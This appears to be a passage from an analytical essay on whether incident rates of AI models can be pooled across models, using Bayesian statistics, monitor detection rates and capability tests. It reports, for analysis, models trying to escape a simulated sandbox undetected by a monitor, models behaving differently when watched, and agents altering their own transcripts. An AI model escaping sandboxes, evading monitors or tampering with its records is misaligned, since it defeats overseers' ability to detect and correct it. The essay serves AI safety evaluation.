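An AI agent's failure is easier to miss than a pump's failure to start. It goes into the record only if somebody notices it, and that is becoming less certain. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report AISI's tests of how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. They conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

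凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The share was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught almost all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. Still, a log of the monitor's alarms in that sandbox would have missed at least 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out, compared with perhaps a tenth of an earlier model's.

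Pooling makes such gaps worse. In the running example's population (a = 2, b = 20), with a block of tasks in place of each year, a model with a true rate of 1.0 and an exposure of 10 would have about ten failures. If monitors recorded all ten, the pooled estimate would be 12/30, or 0.40. If they caught only five of them, the estimate would fall to 7/30, or 0.23.

The obvious correction is to halve the exposure, treating the five recorded failures as all the failures in five blocks of tasks. This returns the model's own-record estimate to the correct value of 1.0, but the pooled estimate rises only to 7/25, or 0.28, because the weight on the population mean increases from 67% to 80%. A model's estimate therefore depends more on other models when it is harder to monitor, even when the analyst knows exactly how many failures she is missing.

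She usually won't know. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, which would make a test record a poor sample of behaviour in use. Unlike pumps, AI agents can influence their own records. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

### Failures that earlier models could not produce

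A clean record is good evidence of safety only if the unit could have failed. An early chatbot that lacked the ability to break into a company's computers had zero exposure to that kind of failure, however many conversations it had. Its clean record should therefore not change an analyst's beliefs about a more capable model.

The gamma-Poisson model doesn't distinguish between AI models that could have caused an incident but didn't and those that couldn't have. It treats all incident-free exposure as evidence of a low rate. Suppose nine older models have each carried out a million tasks without a certain kind of incident, and we want to estimate the rate for a newer, tenth model. If all ten share one rate, the 95% upper limit for the tenth is 3 in 9 million, or one in 3 million tasks. But if none of the nine could have caused the incident, their record provides no basis for that limit.

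When the analyst is unsure whether the older models had the ability, a long clean record can be evidence that they lacked it, which would make the record irrelevant to a model that has it. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that five older models all had the ability or that none did, and each has an exposure of 10. If they had it, their rates follow the running example's population, so she would expect about five failures in total, and the probability of none is (20/30)^10, or 1.7%. If they lacked it, a clean record was certain. After seeing five clean records, she should be 98% sure that the models could not have failed and that their records provide no evidence about a model that can.

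This calculation takes the population for capable models as known. The clean records could also mean that capable models fail much less often than she assumed, and she cannot tell from the counts which explanation is right. Tests of what the older models could do would answer that far better than more months of uneventful use.

New abilities can also come from how people deploy a model. METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Records of agents working alone, however long, would not have included that failure.

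### What pooling has in its favour

One reason to pool evidence across models is that a new model has little of its own. At release it has no record of ordinary use, and testing can't easily make up for that. To be 95% confident that an incident happens on fewer than one task in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tasks with no incident. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES*, which presents a statistical framework from AISI, that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At 100 dollars a task, 30,000 tasks would cost 3 million dollars.

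Models also have much in common. Luettgau and colleagues argue that experience with models from the same family or developer supports a reasonable guess about a new one, so an analyst should state that knowledge instead of treating every level of performance as equally likely. Developers reason similarly about safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic also argued that the assessment would cover future models within a specified scope. This is informal pooling, in which the scope determines which models are treated as exchangeable.

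There is some evidence that even models from different developers give similar answers. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked models from two companies to supply prior estimates for small statistical problems. On two of the data sets, the two companies' answers correlated at 0.985 and 0.991, about as highly as repeated answers from a single model. On breast cancer data, the answers diverged, and one company's model made the predictions worse. Where the answers agree, the models may be making the same mistakes, in which case using both gives an analyst little more information than using one.

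Other measurements count against the claim that successive models are alike. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. This is a change of 2.4 on the log-odds scale, larger than the standard deviation of 1.7 among the four leading models in the table above. At least here, shrinking GPT-6 Astra's rate towards that of OpenAI's previous model would have made the estimate worse.

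Shared safeguards are not a more reliable basis for pooling. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40 times. It adds that protection still varied across companies. Because safeguards improved between generations, pooling the new models with older ones would have made the new ones look worse than they were. Pooling would also have hidden a decline of the same size.

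Few models are available for pooling, which limits the precision of the pooled estimate however much each model is tested. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* shows that if each of M models has its own bias, the variance of the pooled average cannot fall below the variance between models divided by M, even with unlimited answers from each. For the four hallucination rates, the standard error of the centre would be at least 1.7/√4, or 0.85, which is more than a factor of two in the odds. Predicting the rate of a fifth model would add further uncertainty.

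### What published models assume

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". It compares four ways of calculating uncertainty and finds that hierarchical models give the most stable estimates on a benchmark for agents.

Analysts who do use them typically assume a normal population. HiBayES draws each model's log-odds of success from a normal distribution. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* gives each model a normally distributed bias. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how well models handle different languages, summarises the differences between combinations of model and language with a single measure of spread. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes each model by a group average plus its own deviation. It uses the pooled fit mainly to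 check its separate estimates, and pooling hardly changed them.

Other studies pool something different. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a normal population to nine parts of an evaluation and finds almost no variation between them, so pooling them is plainly reasonable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) pools across five laboratory tasks. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Dirichlet prior for the outcomes on each test question and allows the use of earlier evidence "when justified", but leaves the user to make the difficult judgement of when it is.

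A normal population suits these studies because they compare average performance, usually on hundreds or thousands of test questions, and the data soon outweigh the prior. HiBayES needs a prior for σ, the standard deviation between models. One of its examples uses a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, which makes values above 0.2 unlikely, and another uses a scale of 0.5. Luettgau and colleagues recommend mildly informative priors that data can easily overturn, and these priors behave that way with their sample sizes. The same settings could be dangerous for rare incidents.

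If the typical model is known to cause one incident per 1,000 tasks and a new model causes ten in its first 1,000, the first prior gives an estimate of about 1.3 incidents per 1,000 tasks for the new model, even after the analyst uses the ten incidents to update their beliefs about σ. The second gives nearly 8. Both estimates would be lower if the records of other models agreed closely with one another. A default that makes no visible difference on a 3,000-question benchmark could therefore cause an analyst to miss a model that is ten times as dangerous as the rest.

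Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues wrote *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* for the US standards agency NIST. According to NIST's summary, models of this family rely on more assumptions about benchmark data than simpler methods do, but they also provide some ways to check those assumptions. Running the leave-one-out test from the section on outliers on each new release would be a useful check for differences between AI models.

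Nobody seems to have published a pooled estimate of incident rates across frontier models, using any population distribution. Incident counts are only starting to accumulate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Estimating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, so the logs would have to include how many agents ran, for how long and with what access. Without that, an analyst can't tell whether a model has more incidents because it is more dangerous or because it is used more.

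### Conditions for pooling across models

Pooling incident rates across AI models would be defensible under these conditions:

1. All the models could have caused the failure in question. Capability tests have to establish this, and a model that could not have caused it contributes no exposure.
2. The analyst measures exposure in comparable units, such as hours of unsupervised work with a given level of access.
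3. Monitors catch a known share of the failures of each model, and the analyst adjusts for the difference.
4. Failures with a common cause count as one event. The number of agents involved can go into a separate estimate of how severe incidents are.
5. Models in the same group have similar capabilities and safeguards.
6. The population leaves room for an outlying model, through a heavy tail or a separate group.

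The fifth condition is a reason not to group models by release date. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Grouped by capability, they would belong with those older models. They might still need their own group for incident rates, because a developer can't keep control of the safeguards on a model that anyone can download and modify.

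Hallucinations and other common errors could meet most of these conditions, but a new model soon has enough of its own record to make pooling unnecessary. Minor incidents with agents, such as deleting the wrong files, might meet them within one family of models if the developer keeps good logs. Pooling would be most useful for these incidents, because they are too rare to estimate from one model's record but frequent enough across the family to check the assumed population distribution. Catastrophic failures do not meet the first condition, almost by definition, if the worry is about what the newest model can do for the first time.

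A developer could test the method before relying on it, as Gribok and colleagues did with reactors. At each release, the developer would predict the new model's incident rate from earlier models' records, then later compare the prediction with the observed rate. As with the reactors, the useful measure would be how far the method underestimated the rates of the worst models, not its average error. With only a few releases a year, the test would take a long time to show much, and drift would make its results less relevant over time.

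Until such tests exist, it would be prudent to let bad records from related models raise a new model's estimate, but not to let clean records lower it. Bad records could count because a weakness in shared training methods may well carry over. Some harmless models would then face more scrutiny than they need, but this is a modest harm compared with releasing a dangerous model because its predecessors behaved well. New models may also be riskier as a class than old ones, as small hospitals were in Medicare's data, and ordinary two-way shrinkage would hide this too.

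### Where an outlier weight could come from

If the dangerous models form a separate group, the sixth condition requires an outlier weight. An analyst cannot get this weight from incident records but could argue for one from three kinds of evidence.

She could start with how often new releases have differed sharply from earlier ones on properties that testers can measure. Mythos 5.2's result in the sandbox test would count as one such case. If two of the last 20 releases had differed this much, a uniform prior would give a weight of 3/22, or 14%, with a 90% interval from 4% to 27%. This is a rough guide at best, because a release that differs sharply on a measured property need not be much more dangerous or much safer. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate also differed sharply from its predecessor's, but it was an improvement.

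Next, she could revise the weight using tests of the new model, as Youngblood and Atwood proposed for plant inspections. Suppose the starting weight is 5% and the tests find a worrying ability that is five times as likely in a dangerous model as in an ordinary one. The weight rises to 21%. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 57%, but two tests that pick up the same skill should count as one finding.

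The factor of five is a judgement, and for a capability it may be too high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If models can cross a threshold and still pose little risk, crossing it is only moderate evidence of danger. Finding that a model evades monitors, or that its safeguards fail under pressure, should probably shift the weight more.

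The third approach is to turn the question round and ask how large the weight would have to be to change the decision. In the running example, take a model with one clean block of exposure, call a rate above 0.5 unacceptable, and use Austin's rule for comparing the cost of a missed danger with the cost of a false alarm:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Outlier weight above which action is worthwhile |
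|---|---|
| 19 times | 22% |
| 99 times | 4.7% |
| 999 times | 0.3% |

If missing a dangerous model would be about a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, the parties need only agree on whether the weight is above or below about 5%. If it would be a thousand times as bad, a developer who wants to skip further checks has to argue that fewer than one new model in 300 is dangerous. There have been too few frontier models to support that claim by counting.

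The weight should also differ between models. A minor update with the same abilities as its predecessor could reasonably have a low weight. The first model able to cause a new kind of failure needs a much higher one. Lowering that weight would require direct evidence about the model, such as how its safeguards hold up when skilled testers try to defeat them.
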